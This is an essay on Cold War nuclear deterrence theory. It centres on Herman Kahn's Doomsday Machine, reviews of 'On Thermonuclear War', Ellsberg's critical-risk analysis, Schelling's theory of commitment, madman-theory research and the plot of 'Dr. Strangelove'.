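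Kahn was predicting what Western publics would tolerate, and he did not try to show that 200 million deaths were a morally acceptable risk while a billion were not. He knew it was awkward to draw such a line. In the chapter "In Defense of Thinking" from his next book, he asked whether people were really willing to argue that it is all right to risk half a billion or a billion lives but not three billion (Kahn, 1962).

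A failure would also kill people too automatically, with no chance for anyone to intervene or make the final decision. Putting leaders in charge would solve this problem, but a few individuals would then hold the power of life and death over everyone. Perhaps two-thirds of the world's inhabitants, Kahn wrote, "do not feel it is their quarrel but feel it is their world". He thought it might be all right to promise the Soviets that an attack would cost the life of every Soviet citizen, although he personally found even that far too destructive. But he thought threatening bystanders with near annihilation would make the United States look irresponsible.

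A government that threatened general war to prevent minor provocations had a related problem with its allies. "If credible, the threat is too dangerous to be lived with", Kahn wrote, and if it was not credible, the allies would think the protection unreliable.

Many people would see building the machine as the most provocative thing an opponent could do short of attacking, and some considered it worse than an attack because it might kill so many more people. Kahn thought the West would take desperate measures before giving in to a Soviet government that built such a machine or threatened to. He also thought the West would not knowingly build a system that forced the Soviets to build a Doomsday Machine in self-defence. A government that built the device to end its worries about attack could therefore provoke an attack before finishing it.

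Moral and political objections aside, Kahn thought neither superpower would build a Doomsday Machine, mainly because both were content enough with the world as it was. The United States already had a great deal, and the Soviet Union also had much and expected to get a great deal more without running excessive risks.

This last reason depends on who the owner is, so Kahn asked when it might fail. He did not think any nation would build a Doomsday Machine inadvertently. His former RAND colleague Daniel Ellsberg later disputed this in *Omnicide*, arguing that both superpowers already had one. Kahn could easily imagine a contented country wishing it had such a machine in a desperate crisis, but he thought the crisis would be over before the project got started.

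Kahn worried more about a dissatisfied country. He thought that within one to three decades a nation might be rich and skilled enough to build the machine and desperate or ambitious enough to gamble everything, like Germany in 1933. His leading candidate for the following decade or two was China. He thought such a country would probably use the machine as a shield rather than threaten to destroy the world unless it got its way. Safe from attack, it could bully its neighbours and threaten to destroy two or three cities of any outside power that interfered. He expected that an American government that accepted such an exchange of cities would be finished politically, while the Chinese government would suffer only "some serious inconvenience". He therefore thought Washington and Moscow had a clear common interest in preventing such a situation.

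Szilard had imagined a losing government threatening universal death to stop an enemy's advance, but Kahn worried that an ambitious country would use the threat to make its own advances safer. His worry seems to have faded within a few years. According to The New York Review of Books, his 1965 book *On Escalation* estimated that a machine would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion and dismissed it as impractical and unlikely to affect international relations directly.

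Kahn did not list disbelief among his objections to the machine. When he said that threats of world annihilation would not be credible, he meant threats by people who would have to choose to carry them out, over something less than an attack on their own country. He thought the machine's operation was in principle so simple and reliable "that one can really believe it would work". In his account, the Hurry machine ends the world even if the Soviets are convinced that it works as advertised. In the terms of Schelling's theory of commitment, its owners have already given up the choice of whether to carry out the threat. An enemy might still doubt that a government had really built the machine and left it switched on, especially since Kahn thought that no sensible government would, but he did not make that argument.

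### The colonel who never asked

Kahn had once been wary of mentioning the machine "for fear that some colonel" would issue a General Operating Requirement or a Development Planning Objective for it. The armed forces used these documents to request new weapons. He had some reason to worry, since the Air Force had been interested in 1,000-megaton bombs two years before.

Over two years of briefings, Kahn was surprised by how unanimously people rejected the machine. He wrote that it "just does not look professional" to senior officers, and that in a way it threatened them with a fourth service that would compete with the Army, Navy and Air Force. Senior civilians liked it even less. Kahn thought that most decision makers, if forced to choose, would accommodate the enemy to the point of surrender or run a large risk of surprise attack before they would buy a Doomsday Machine.

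More than a few scientists and engineers were nonetheless attracted to the Doomsday Machine, because, Kahn thought, they overemphasized the aim of making deterrence as effective as possible. He found this "disquieting" and wondered whether it reflected a weakness in technical education. He took comfort that building one would be expensive, so even these enthusiasts were unlikely to get a project started.

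Kahn is the only source for these reactions. If he presented the machine in his briefings as he does in the book, as a caricature he was about to reject, it isn't surprising that most of the audience agreed with him. Those who disagreed are better evidence for his argument, because they show that intelligent people who judged a deterrent only by how well it deterred could reach the conclusion he meant as absurd.

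### What the caricature was aimed at

Kahn said that the three devices would help clarify the strategic thinking of his time. His complaint about the enthusiasts shows that he wanted to correct the idea that a deterrent's only job is to make an attack as unattractive as possible. By that standard, more destruction and less human choice always look like improvements, and the Doomsday Machine takes both to the limit. Anyone who rejects it has to admit that what happens if deterrence fails also matters, and Kahn wanted strategists to consider this for every other weapon.

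Kahn was responding to the belief that nuclear war would be mutual annihilation and therefore would not happen. He thought this belief was comforting, because the violence of war would itself prevent war, and cheap, because a country that accepted it need not spend much on anything else. A Hoover Institution account of Kahn's book sets it against the popular mood of the late 1950s, when Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* had dramatized human extinction in a nuclear war. Kahn used government data on the effects of nuclear weapons to argue that "disasters come in very different sizes". He wanted the country to prepare to limit the damage, through civil defence and other measures, and to be able to fight, survive and end a war.

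Kahn used the machine as one step in a larger argument, and a reader could agree with him about the machine and reject the rest. Even if some deterrents are too destructive, that does not mean a country can survive a nuclear war in tolerable condition, or that preparing to survive one makes it less likely.

### The reviews

In February 1961 a Harvard Crimson reviewer predicted that anyone who managed to read the book would probably become "damned mad", and that the direction of their anger would depend almost entirely on their existing views.

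The most notorious attack came from James R. Newman, a mathematician and an editor of Scientific American. Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher* (2005), a review of a later book about Kahn, quotes Newman as asking whether Herman Kahn really existed, since "No one could think like this." Newman called *On Thermonuclear War* "a moral tract on mass murder" that explained how to plan it and get away with it. He also accused Kahn of "bloodthirsty irrationality", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Deterrent Dialogue* (1963). Based on the same book, the physicist Ralph Lapp classified Kahn as a "disarmamentor", and the magazine judged Lapp probably closer to the truth.

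Other critics ridiculed the book. *And Where Will I Get A Malted?*, in Dissent, was a comic sketch about a man who could sleep anywhere and had slept through seven big fires. In *Closed System*, in New Left Review, Alan Shuttleworth agreed that civil defence could reduce the casualties of a nuclear war, but added that a war on earth would also kill very few people if everyone moved to the moon.

In *Agonising Misappraisal*, a review for The Spectator, the British physicist Rudolf Peierls (1961) accepted that Kahn's calculations were no doubt correct but objected to the assumptions behind them. Kahn assumed that a rational attacker would use his weapons on bases, not cities, and that a working government would ration food and petrol afterwards. Kahn had also studied radioactivity, physical destruction and casualties separately, and Peierls was staggered to read on page 92 that if they all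 happened together, "one cannot help but have some doubts". Peierls concluded that Kahn had not shown that the United States could tolerate the loss of its major cities and perhaps 20 million casualties, even with planning and civil defence.

Peierls also attacked Kahn's strategic reasoning. Kahn wanted civil defence partly so that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over provocations short of a direct attack. Peierls agreed that no sane government would use nuclear weapons, whatever the provocation, if both sides knew that any use was bound to destroy them both. But he thought uncertainty already restrained both sides, since each feared that too much tension might end in a major nuclear war even if starting one was crazy. If he was right, a government could deter smaller aggressions without a believable plan for surviving nuclear war, and Kahn's preparations lost one of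 their main purposes. Peierls himself wanted substantial disarmament.

In 1962 Kahn replied that some of his critics had raised real questions of strategy or method, but that much of the criticism concerned whether anyone should have written such a book at all. He compared those critics to ancient kings who punished messengers for bringing bad news. He wrote that nobody expects a surgical textbook to caption a picture "A particularly deplorable tumor", and that he was tempted to ask people who disliked the "icy rationality" of RAND, "Would you prefer a warm, human error?" He also complained that critics rarely made a serious attack on the analysts' models and assumptions, though Peierls had done so the year before.

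The reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought people had a better reason for their horror than squeamishness. They feared that nuclear war would become more likely if it seemed more ordinary, so they did not want anyone to take the mystery out of it. Kahn had a similar complaint about the Homicide Pact, which he thought dangerous because it had stopped seeming bizarre. His critics thought he was making nuclear war itself seem less bizarre.

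Kahn's defenders say critics misunderstood what he was arguing against. In 1965 a reviewer in The Harvard Crimson wrote that Kahn was not "advocating" or "justifying" mass murder and wanted to avoid nuclear war. The reviewer added that refusing to take Kahn seriously hid the real weaknesses of his approach. The editor who introduced the 2014 reprint of the Doomsday passage claimed that nobody had opposed "Doomsday Machine-like thinking" more than Kahn.

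This defence is right, and people did misread the passage, especially after the film *Dr. Strangelove* parodied the machine in 1964. In Times Higher Education's *Prophet of doom who saw hell on earth* (2005), Jack Harris called the machine Kahn's "most notorious concept" and the ultimate extension of mutual assured destruction, a policy he thought Kahn was comfortable with. Kahn had offered the machine as a reason to distrust that policy. But the defence does not answer Newman's or Peierls's objections. The lines people usually quote from Newman are about planning and justifying mass killing, and Peierls's review does not discuss the machine. Both men objected to Kahn's wish for the country to prepare to fight a nuclear war and recover from it.

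Some readers accepted Kahn's account of the danger but not his remedy. Reason's *On Herman Kahn* quotes Norman Podhoretz, the editor of *Commentary*, as writing that he would far sooner send a sceptic to Kahn's works than to those of the nuclear pacifists to show that there was no security in the balance of terror.

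## Why is a threat to kill oneself along with the enemy hard to believe?

Kahn's machine would go off without an order. If leaders kept the final decision, an enemy would have to judge whether those leaders would ever give an order that killed them too. Strategists had been arguing about this since the mid-1950s, when an ordinary nuclear war already seemed likely to ruin both superpowers.

### How small a risk is enough

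Huge threats are attractive because an enemy doesn't have to think them likely. Suppose that a government, the challenger, would gain *G* by acting if nobody resisted, and would lose *L* if its opponent carried out a threat. If the challenger puts the probability of punishment at *p*, acting brings it (1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L* on average. Holding back is better when

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

This is the earlier condition, *p* × *C* > *G*, for a challenger who loses the gain if punished. *C* is then the lost gain plus the damage, or *G* + *L*.

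If a challenger would gain 1 by going unpunished and lose 9 if punished, it holds back when it thinks the chance of punishment is above 10 per cent. If it would lose 999, it holds back when it thinks the chance is above 0.1 per cent. A challenger that sees only a 1 per cent chance that its opponent means the threat would therefore be deterred only by the larger one.

Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk". He developed the idea as an economist at RAND and presented it in lectures in Boston in March 1959. One of those lectures, reprinted as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), describes a game in which the victim of a threat can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept resistance or punish it. The threatener succeeds if the victim thinks the risk of punishment is greater than the critical risk.

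The threshold depends on what the threatener demands as well as on the punishment. Ellsberg (1970), in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, used the threshold to explain why American pressure worked on the Soviet Union in 1962 but failed on North Vietnam, a much weaker opponent. Khrushchev could take his missiles out of Cuba without endangering his government's survival. The United States was telling the North Vietnamese to give up the war in the South, which mattered far more to them, so they would have needed to be much surer of disaster before they gave in. They also found the American threats less believable.

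The formula treats *p* as fixed, but as in the simple model, *p* may fall as *L* grows if the threatener would also suffer *L*. Ellsberg said that threats are generally inherently implausible, because carrying them out would harm the threatener or be irrational.

### Solving the game from the end

A two-move game shows the problem. The challenger moves first and either leaves things as they are or seizes something. If the challenger seizes something, the threatener either concedes it or carries out a threat to destroy both countries. The numbers below are invented, and only their order matters.

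| Outcome | Threatener | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| The challenger holds back | 0 | 0 |
| The challenger acts and the threatener concedes | −10 | +10 |
| The challenger acts and the threatener destroys both | −1,000 | −1,000 |

By the threshold formula, the challenger should hold back if it sees more than about a 1 per cent chance of destruction (10 divided by 1,010). But once the challenger has acted, the threatener can accept a loss of 10 or carry out the threat and lose 1,000, so it will accept the loss of 10. The challenger can work this out in advance, so it puts *p* at zero, acts and gains 10.

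The game has another solution, in which the threatener plans to destroy both countries and the challenger, believing this, holds back. Neither side could then do better by changing only its own plan. The threatener loses nothing by planning this, because the challenger never tests the threat. *Credible Commitments*, a set of university lecture notes, makes the general point that a threat is a burden to its maker when it fails to influence the opponent, whereas a promise is a burden when it succeeds.

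The German economist Reinhard Selten found a way to rule out such solutions in 1965, while studying competition between firms. His test, called subgame perfection, requires a plan to be the best choice at every point where a player might have to act, including points the plan is meant to prevent anyone from reaching. The plan to destroy both countries fails this test at the second move, because the threatener would then do better not to carry it out.

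Making the weapon more destructive doesn't make the threat more credible. If each side would lose a million instead of a thousand in mutual destruction, the probability of retaliation needed to deter the challenger falls to about 1 in 100,000, but the threatener would still rather concede and lose 10. The threat passes Selten's test only if the threatener would lose more by conceding than by carrying it out.

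A country whose cities an enemy has just destroyed may have little left to protect by holding back, and ordinary retaliation might leave it hardly worse off. This is one reason strategists found a threat to answer a direct attack easier to believe than a threat to start a nuclear war over something smaller. But a weapon that kills everyone would also kill the country's own survivors and the people of every neutral country, so leaders who cared about any of them would have a reason not to use it even after a direct attack.

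### Dulles's critics

William Kaufmann, a specialist in international affairs, made much the same argument about massive retaliation in "The Requirements of Deterrence" (1954). *Realistically imagining the unimaginable* (Li, 2018), a thesis on Kaufmann's career, quotes his three conditions. An enemy must believe that the United States is able to act, that the losses it inflicts would exceed the enemy's gains, and that it "really would act" as it said. Kaufmann thought Dulles's policy failed on all three.

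Kaufmann's main evidence about American intentions was the Korean War. Dulles had cited Korea as a case where threatening a wider war had worked. Kaufmann pointed out that the United States had taken 137,000 casualties there without using nuclear weapons. An enemy planning another local war could reasonably expect the same restraint.

Kaufmann wanted stronger conventional (non-nuclear) forces. In the game above, such forces give the threatener a third choice at the second move, which is worse than conceding one small thing but far better than destruction. He thought showing a willingness to fight as in Korea would give the United States a reasonable chance of preventing attacks in distant regions. He later wrote that "a hundred Koreas would still be cheaper" than a nuclear exchange with the Soviet Union.

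The March 1954 essay *Observations on Massive Retaliation* (Teaching American History) asked what would happen if the country to be punished could "retaliate against the retaliation". It argued that the threat of atomic attack was a sure deterrent only for a country with a monopoly or a vast superiority in atomic weapons. It also suggested that saving money might explain the whole policy, counting at least 15 references to cost in a speech of about 3,500 words.

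The essay also warned that troop cuts would make a president more tempted to use atomic weapons, which is in tension with the complaint that nobody would believe Dulles. The administration was cutting three Army divisions and 100,000 naval personnel. With fewer troops, a president facing a local attack would more often have to choose between doing nothing and dropping an atomic bomb. The cuts might therefore have made the threat somewhat more believable, but they would also have made a small war more likely to become a nuclear one.

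In 1956 Henry Kissinger, then a young scholar of strategy, argued in *Force and Diplomacy in the Nuclear Age* that the problem would get worse as the Soviet stockpile grew. Americans would become more reluctant to risk all-out war, and interests they had called vital would start to look peripheral. He also thought it made "all the difference" which side had to start the nuclear war. With enough kinds of forces, the Soviets could create situations that the United States could escape only by starting one.

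### Allies and small steps

The threat to fight a nuclear war for an ally was the hardest to make believable. In *Deterrence: From Cold War to Long War* (2008), a history of RAND's research, Austin Long describes the central question as how the United States could convince the Soviet Union that it would attack over Berlin once the Soviets could strike back at the United States. Bernard Brodie, one of the first theorists of nuclear deterrence, thought such threats had an air of unreality. Schelling distinguished a warning, which tells an enemy what one would want to do anyway, from a threat, which commits one to something not clearly in one's interest. Promising to retaliate for an attack on West Berlin was a threat in this sense, whereas promising to retaliate for an attack on American cities was only a warning.

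Allies also have to decide whether to believe the promise, and they consider more than weapons. In *Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad*, Webley-Brown and Sukin (2025) used a survey experiment in several countries to study how American domestic politics affects foreign trust in American nuclear protection. They found that public polarization in the United States undermines that trust whichever party controls the White House or Congress, according to the Peace Research Center Prague, where Sukin is a researcher. The survey measured the views of foreign publics, which may differ from those of governments with access to American officials and war plans.

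An opponent can exploit the same weakness through small encroachments. Schelling's example was a child who is told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in the water, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and no single step seems to justify a punishment. In the two-move game, a hundred concessions of 10 would add up to the same loss as mutual destruction, 1,000. But the threatener faces the concessions one at a time, and each time losing another 10 is better than losing 1,000, so the threatener concedes.

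Kahn saw this danger over Berlin. The Soviets had told the Americans that they would kill any soldiers and burn any tanks sent to defend the city, and that Soviet rockets would deter an all-out war. Kahn wrote that if violence and defeat were really the only alternatives, the Soviets could probably talk the Americans into some face-saving way of losing the city.

Political scientists call a more general version of the problem the stability-instability paradox. If nuclear weapons make a large war too dangerous, each side may feel freer to start small ones, expecting the other not to escalate. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, describes this as an unintended consequence of deterrence. In a recent case, in June 2025, Ukraine's security services hid short-range drones in cargo trucks near Russian air bases and used them to strike deep inside Russia,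 which did not respond with nuclear weapons. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) takes the attack as a sign that adversaries are increasingly willing to hit nuclear states with conventional weapons.

### Ellsberg's objection to a plausible first strike

Kahn's remedy was to keep American losses low through civil defence and attacks on Soviet missiles, which would change the numbers in the game. Suppose the United States would lose 100 if the Soviets invaded and took Western Europe, but only 50 in a nuclear war that it started itself. The United States would then choose war at the second move, and the Soviets would know it.

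Ellsberg thought that this would make a Soviet attack more likely. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, described each superpower as choosing between waiting and striking. Soviet leaders would rather wait than strike if they were sure the Americans would also wait. But they might prefer to strike if they thought an American attack was likely enough, because being struck first would be worse than striking first. Their critical risk, in this case, is the probability of an American attack at which the two choices look equally good:

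(value of peace − value of striking first) / (value of peace − value of being struck first).

Suppose the Soviets value peace at 0, striking first at −60 and being struck first at −100. Their critical risk, the probability of an American attack above which they would do better to strike first, is then 60 per cent. Ellsberg asked what would happen if the United States put missiles in unprotected sites in Europe. A well-planned Soviet attack would destroy most of them on the ground, so the value of striking first would hardly change, but an American first strike would do more damage. If that lowered the value of being struck first to −200, the critical risk would fall to 30 per cent, and a false alarm the Soviets would once have ignored might be enough to make them attack. They would also have more reason to expect an American strike, because the missiles would make striking first more attractive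 to the Americans.

The same reasoning applies to anything that makes an American first strike look like a good idea. Ellsberg acknowledged Kahn's point that a stronger first-strike force might discourage lesser provocations, but said he shared the objections to this policy and that it would conflict with deterring a Soviet attack. He had already argued in his third lecture in 1959, reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Atomic War Possible In Spite of Danger, Ellsberg Asserts*, that the Soviets might attack if Khrushchev became convinced that an American first strike had some probability.

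Kahn reasonably asked people who rejected his remedy what would keep the enemy's response to limited American forces within acceptable limits if the United States had only those forces and threats of mutual homicide. Ellsberg's analysis does not answer this question, but it means that Kahn could not make the threat of a first strike believable without also giving the Soviets a reason to strike first.

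### Anger, duty and a slight doubt

The two-move game assumes that the threatener calmly compares losses after the challenger has acted, and real leaders may not. Kahn expected a president's anger to cool before he retaliated, but an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, which leaves little time for that. Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat plausible: to bind oneself irrevocably, to put up something of value that one would forfeit by backing down, to leave the victim unsure what would be rational, and to appear irrational. He added that a leader could actually be irrational, as Hitler was.

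Duty may have the same effect as anger. Long quotes the RAND analyst Paul Kecskemeti, who argued in 1960 that deterrence cannot work without unconditional commitments, such as fighting back when attacked or honouring an alliance. Kecskemeti accepted that such decisions "are not rational" in the sense of maximizing one's gains. To a leader who felt bound in this way, conceding would seem worse than death. Long judges that such a commitment was credible for an attack on the United States itself but not for an attack on an ally. A commitment to use a doomsday weapon would be even less credible, since someone who felt obliged to avenge his country might feel no obligation to kill neutrals and his surviving compatriots.

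Another reply accepts that retaliation would probably make no sense, but holds that even a small chance of it can be enough to deter. In the game above, a challenger who thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the threatener is angry, dutiful or mad enough to destroy both countries can expect to lose about 10 on average by acting, and so holds back. In 1983 McGeorge Bundy, formerly Kennedy's national security adviser, called this "existential deterrence", because it comes from the existence of the weapons. As long as each side has some that would survive an attack, neither can be sure what the other would do, and with so much to lose, that uncertainty is enough to deter them. Szilard had given Brown essentially this answer in 1950.

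Whether this reply works for ever larger threats depends on how *p* behaves when it is already small. If there is always some minimum chance that a leader will do something insane, a larger *L* always makes the threat stronger. If the chance keeps shrinking as the consequences get worse, it may fall faster than the threshold does. Nobody can measure probabilities this small, and leaders may not treat one in a thousand and one in a million very differently. Perkovich thinks people are afraid even to get close to nuclear war, and that this fear is not really a calculation of this kind. That supports Bundy's view, because it suggests that leaders stay well away from the threshold without knowing where it is.

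Anyone can claim to be serious, so an enemy may discount the claim. Inkstick's *In a Nuclear World, Arms Control Is the Only True Deterrent* argues that the enemy can't so easily dismiss weapons for which it can find no purpose except retaliation. The possibility that their owner would retaliate is then serious enough to deter the enemy.

A government that hopes to frighten its enemy with a small risk of destruction has to run the same risk itself. Existential deterrence should therefore work better for protecting what a country already has than for taking something new. Long points to experiments in which people took more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, which would strengthen the defender's position.

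### Who believes nuclear threats?

Studies of actual crises partly support this. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann compiled about 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded, under threat, that another change its behavior. Nuclear states did no better than others at getting what they demanded. In *Nuclear Coercion in Myth and Reality*, the last chapter of their book, they conclude that nuclear blackmail fails because threats to launch a nuclear attack for offensive political ends "fundamentally lack credibility". CNAS (2014), a Washington think tank, discussed their work alongside a study by Matthew Kroenig, who found that the side with the larger arsenal tended to win crises between nuclear powers.

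These studies provide less evidence about deterrence. If a slight doubt keeps a challenger from ever acting, that challenger does not appear in a list of threats, so the cases where existential deterrence worked best are the hardest to count.

Voice of America counted 135 Russian "nuclear threats" during the war in Ukraine between February 2022 and December 2024, and Perkovich judged that only one was serious. It came in September 2022, as Russian forces were retreating, when Putin said that Russia would use all available weapons to defend its territory and added, "This is not a bluff". American intelligence agencies had also intercepted Russian military communications, and they told President Biden that there was up to a 50 per cent chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if its lines collapsed and its control of Crimea was in doubt. Most of the other statements reminded people that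 Russia had nuclear weapons, with no change in the readiness of its forces.

Russia's threat was very different from a threat of mutual suicide, because Russia would have used short-range nuclear weapons against a country that had none, and could hope that the United States would not respond in kind. American officials believed the threat because Russia was losing badly and seemed to be preparing to act.

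A threat that officials think hollow can still frighten voters and so affect policy. Wucherpfennig and colleagues surveyed Germans and found that many considered the Russian threats credible, and that those who did were much less willing to send modern weapons to Ukraine. A study of the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Italy, described in LMU's *Study*, found that most people supported military aid, but that the danger of nuclear escalation reduced their support while economic costs hardly affected it. The German survey measured only opinions, so it doesn't show that any government changed its decision.

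Richard Nixon tried to make himself more frightening by seeming unable to control his temper. *Four Types of Madness* (2019), a paper by Roseanne McManus, quotes his plan to let the North Vietnamese hear that "We can't restrain him when he is angry" and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. He expected Ho Chi Minh to be in Paris within two days, begging for peace. In 1969 Nixon and Kissinger put American nuclear forces on alert to make the Soviets press North Vietnam for concessions. Perkovich writes that neither the Soviet nor the North Vietnamese government appeared to be affected.

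McManus (2021), in *Crazy Like a Fox*, made the first large statistical test of this "madman theory", using news reports to measure which leaders had a reputation for madness. Such a reputation made leaders less able to deter challenges in general. In crises it sometimes hurt them too, but could help under certain conditions. A Tufts University commentary quotes a later paper in which she found that a "slight" reputation for madness may help.

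A deterrent threat also needs a believable promise that restraint will be rewarded. In a talk summarized in CEIBS's *Crazy Like a Fox*, McManus argued that a leader who seems mad makes more believable threats but less believable promises of peace. Seeming mad therefore raises both *p*, the enemy's chance of being hit if it attacks, and *q*, its chance of being hit even if it holds back, so the threat may end up no stronger.

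Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius*, was somewhat more favourable to the madman theory. In five survey experiments, he found that seeming mad gave a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries, but did the leader significant political harm at home that might cancel them. Neither McManus's study of real leaders nor Schwartz's surveys could test how a government would react to a threat to destroy everyone.

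## Can giving up the choice in advance make the threat believable?

In the two-move game, the threat to destroy both countries failed because the threatener still had a choice after the challenger acted. It would lose 10 by conceding and 1,000 by retaliating, so it conceded. Suppose the threatener can first install a device that will automatically destroy both countries if the challenger seizes anything, and show the device to the challenger. Doing this lowers the threatener's payoff by 1.

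Without the device, the game goes as before and the threatener loses 10. With it, nobody has a decision to make after the challenger's move. The challenger loses 1,000 by acting and nothing by holding back, so it holds back. The threatener foresees that it will lose 1 with the device instead of 10 without it, and installs the device.

This solution passes Selten's test because it never requires the threatener to choose something that would hurt it. The threatener would still rather concede than die, but it can no longer choose to concede.

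The challenger should hold back if it thinks there is more than about a 1 per cent chance that the device exists and works, the same critical risk as before. Installing the device is worthwhile for the threatener only if the chance of it ever going off, for any reason, is below about 0.9 per cent. At about 0.9 per cent, the expected loss equals the 10 the threatener would lose by conceding.

### Schelling on binding oneself

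Schelling worked out the theory behind this earlier move in a 1956 journal article, *An Essay on Bargaining*, which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself", and his main example was buying a house.

A buyer thinks a house is worth $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. He can say $16,000 is his limit, but the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with someone else that he will pay no more than $16,000, and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Paying even $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet can only take $16,000 or lose the sale.

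Schelling also pointed out that the seller could offer the person who holds the bet a small sum to cancel it. That person would do well to accept, because he gets nothing if the house sells for $16,000. A commitment therefore fails if someone who can release the buyer from it is willing to do so.

Giving up the choice in advance matters more for a threat of mutual harm than for a house purchase, because whoever makes the threat has no incentive to carry it out. The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other and the one who swerves loses. Schelling describes a driver who speeds up until he cannot stop, which leaves the other driver with what lawyers call the "last clear chance" to avoid a crash.

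In a more famous version, which Kahn used in *On Escalation*, a driver pulls off his steering wheel and throws it out of the window. Kahn added that this wins if the other driver is watching, but that the first driver has a problem if the other isn't watching or throws out his own wheel too. Collins's course notes, *Strategic moves and commitment*, use the same example to teach that a commitment must be observable and irreversible.

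In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling applied the idea to a threat to destroy the world. If the United States could make the Soviets believe it would start a general war over every small infraction, he wrote, it could lay down whatever rules it liked. Arranging things so that it had to carry out the threat would not even be crazy, provided that the Soviets understood the consequences and could control themselves. By arranging that it might have to blow up the world, the United States would avoid having to do so. But he said it would be hard to make anyone believe this, and he did not propose trying.

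People proposed milder versions for real forces. Some French commentators wanted to put France's nuclear force legally beyond civilian control, because nobody expected a civilian government to order an attack on the Soviet Union that would bring about France's own destruction. Others suggested giving nuclear weapons to German troops, who might be less reluctant than Americans to use them early in a war. Both schemes would have given the decision to people thought more willing to use the weapons, but those people could still have refused.

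### Testing the machine

For a commitment to work, it must be irreversible, the opponent must know about it and believe it, and it must come before the opponent has committed itself. A doomsday machine meets some of these conditions well and others poorly.

The commitment must be irreversible. Kahn's machine meets this condition in theory, since no person could stop it, but its owner would badly want an override. Schelling noted that once a threat has failed to deter, both sides have an interest in undoing the commitment, because it no longer serves any purpose. After five bombs had exploded over the United States, the American and Soviet governments would both want the machine turned off.

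If the challenger knows that there is an override, the game goes back to its earlier form. The challenger acts, and the threatener switches off the device and concedes. The threatener might do better by keeping the override secret, which would give it the deterrent without the catastrophe. The challenger would probably suspect an override anyway, because any sensible government would want one. With the numbers above, though, attacking would be worthwhile only if the challenger were about 99 per cent sure that the override existed and that someone would use it in time.

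An override also gives an enemy someone to put pressure on. Schelling mentioned trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and locks, and time locks on bank vaults. These protect the driver and the bank's staff because threatening someone who cannot open the door is pointless. A president known to hold the off switch would not have that protection.

The machine would also need maintenance, so its owner would in effect decide every day to leave it on. That would matter little in a surprise missile attack. But a challenger who increased the pressure over several months, as Kahn imagined the Soviets doing over Berlin, would give the owner time to dismantle the machine or narrow its instructions.

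The owner has to tell the opponent about the machine before the opponent decides what to do. This is the condition that fails in *Dr. Strangelove*, although it looks like the easiest to meet, since governments are good at making announcements.

A doomsday machine can make the threat believable because an enemy no longer has to guess what a president would do. The enemy only needs to know whether the Americans have built the machine and whether it works, and both are questions of fact that spies can investigate.

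Schelling observed that it is easier to prove something true than something false, because an honest person can open his books to an auditor. The owner of a doomsday machine could invite enemy engineers to inspect it, but they would learn where it was and how it worked, which might help them disable it. They might also find the override. No one could demonstrate the whole machine, because a full test would kill everybody.

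The size of the punishment can also make an automatic threat hard to believe. Schelling argued that a threat large enough to succeed cannot be too large, since nobody has to carry it out, unless its size makes it hard to believe. Threatening to destroy a city over a parking offence would be too large only if the motorist thought the threat "too awful to be real" and parked there anyway. An enemy might likewise assume that no government would build a machine to kill all of humanity, and dismiss true reports of one.

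Schelling imagined a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Whoever makes an offer first and adds those words wins the bargain, because the other person can only accept it or walk away. If they bargain by letter, however, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives, leaving both stuck with incompatible demands. He thought that fear of this outcome would discourage people from committing.

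Whether two doomsday machines would conflict in this way depends on what their owners forbid. Two machines that go off only after a nuclear attack can coexist, because both governments can refrain from attacking. But if one goes off unless Western troops leave Berlin and the other goes off if they are forced out, no course of action satisfies both. Kahn's two criminal codes conflicted because each forbade the other side's machine.

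A commitment can also come too late. Schelling wrote that if the challenger has already bound itself, a new threat cannot deter it and only makes the disaster certain. A machine announced after an invasion had begun would have to make the invader retreat in public, which is much harder than persuading it not to invade. A machine is also poorly suited to forcing a retreat because it cannot bargain over the terms.

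### The machine nobody had announced

Stanley Kubrick's black comedy *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) is about a commitment that is real and irreversible but unknown to the other side. An American general sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union without the president's authority. The president calls in the Soviet ambassador, who learns from Moscow that his government has just switched on a Doomsday Machine. The machine will kill all human and animal life if a nuclear attack hits the Soviet Union or if anyone tries to disarm it.

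The president's scientific adviser, Dr. Strangelove, explains that the machine serves its purpose only if other countries know about it, and he demands to know why the Soviets kept it secret. The ambassador says the premier meant to announce it at the Party Congress on Monday, because he loves surprises. The two governments try together to recall the bombers or shoot them down, but one damaged plane gets through and drops its bomb.

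In the game, the Americans put the chance of automatic retaliation at zero, so the machine did not affect their actions. The Soviets ran the machine's full risk from the day they switched it on, but would get no deterrence until the day they planned to announce it. Announcing it before switching it on would have been much safer, because the threat would have been a bluff for a few days, with no active machine to go off by accident.

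Announcing the machine might not have stopped Ripper, though. Schelling's argument requires the opposing leaders to be in control of their own side, and the president had lost control of one of his generals. Knowing about the machine would have given the president a strong reason to guard his bombers more closely, but a man who had already decided to start a nuclear war over fluoride might not have cared. Publicity alone could not have fixed the failure in the film, since deterrence works only on the people who make the decision. The real Soviet system, Perimeter, was also kept secret, though not for the reason given in the film.

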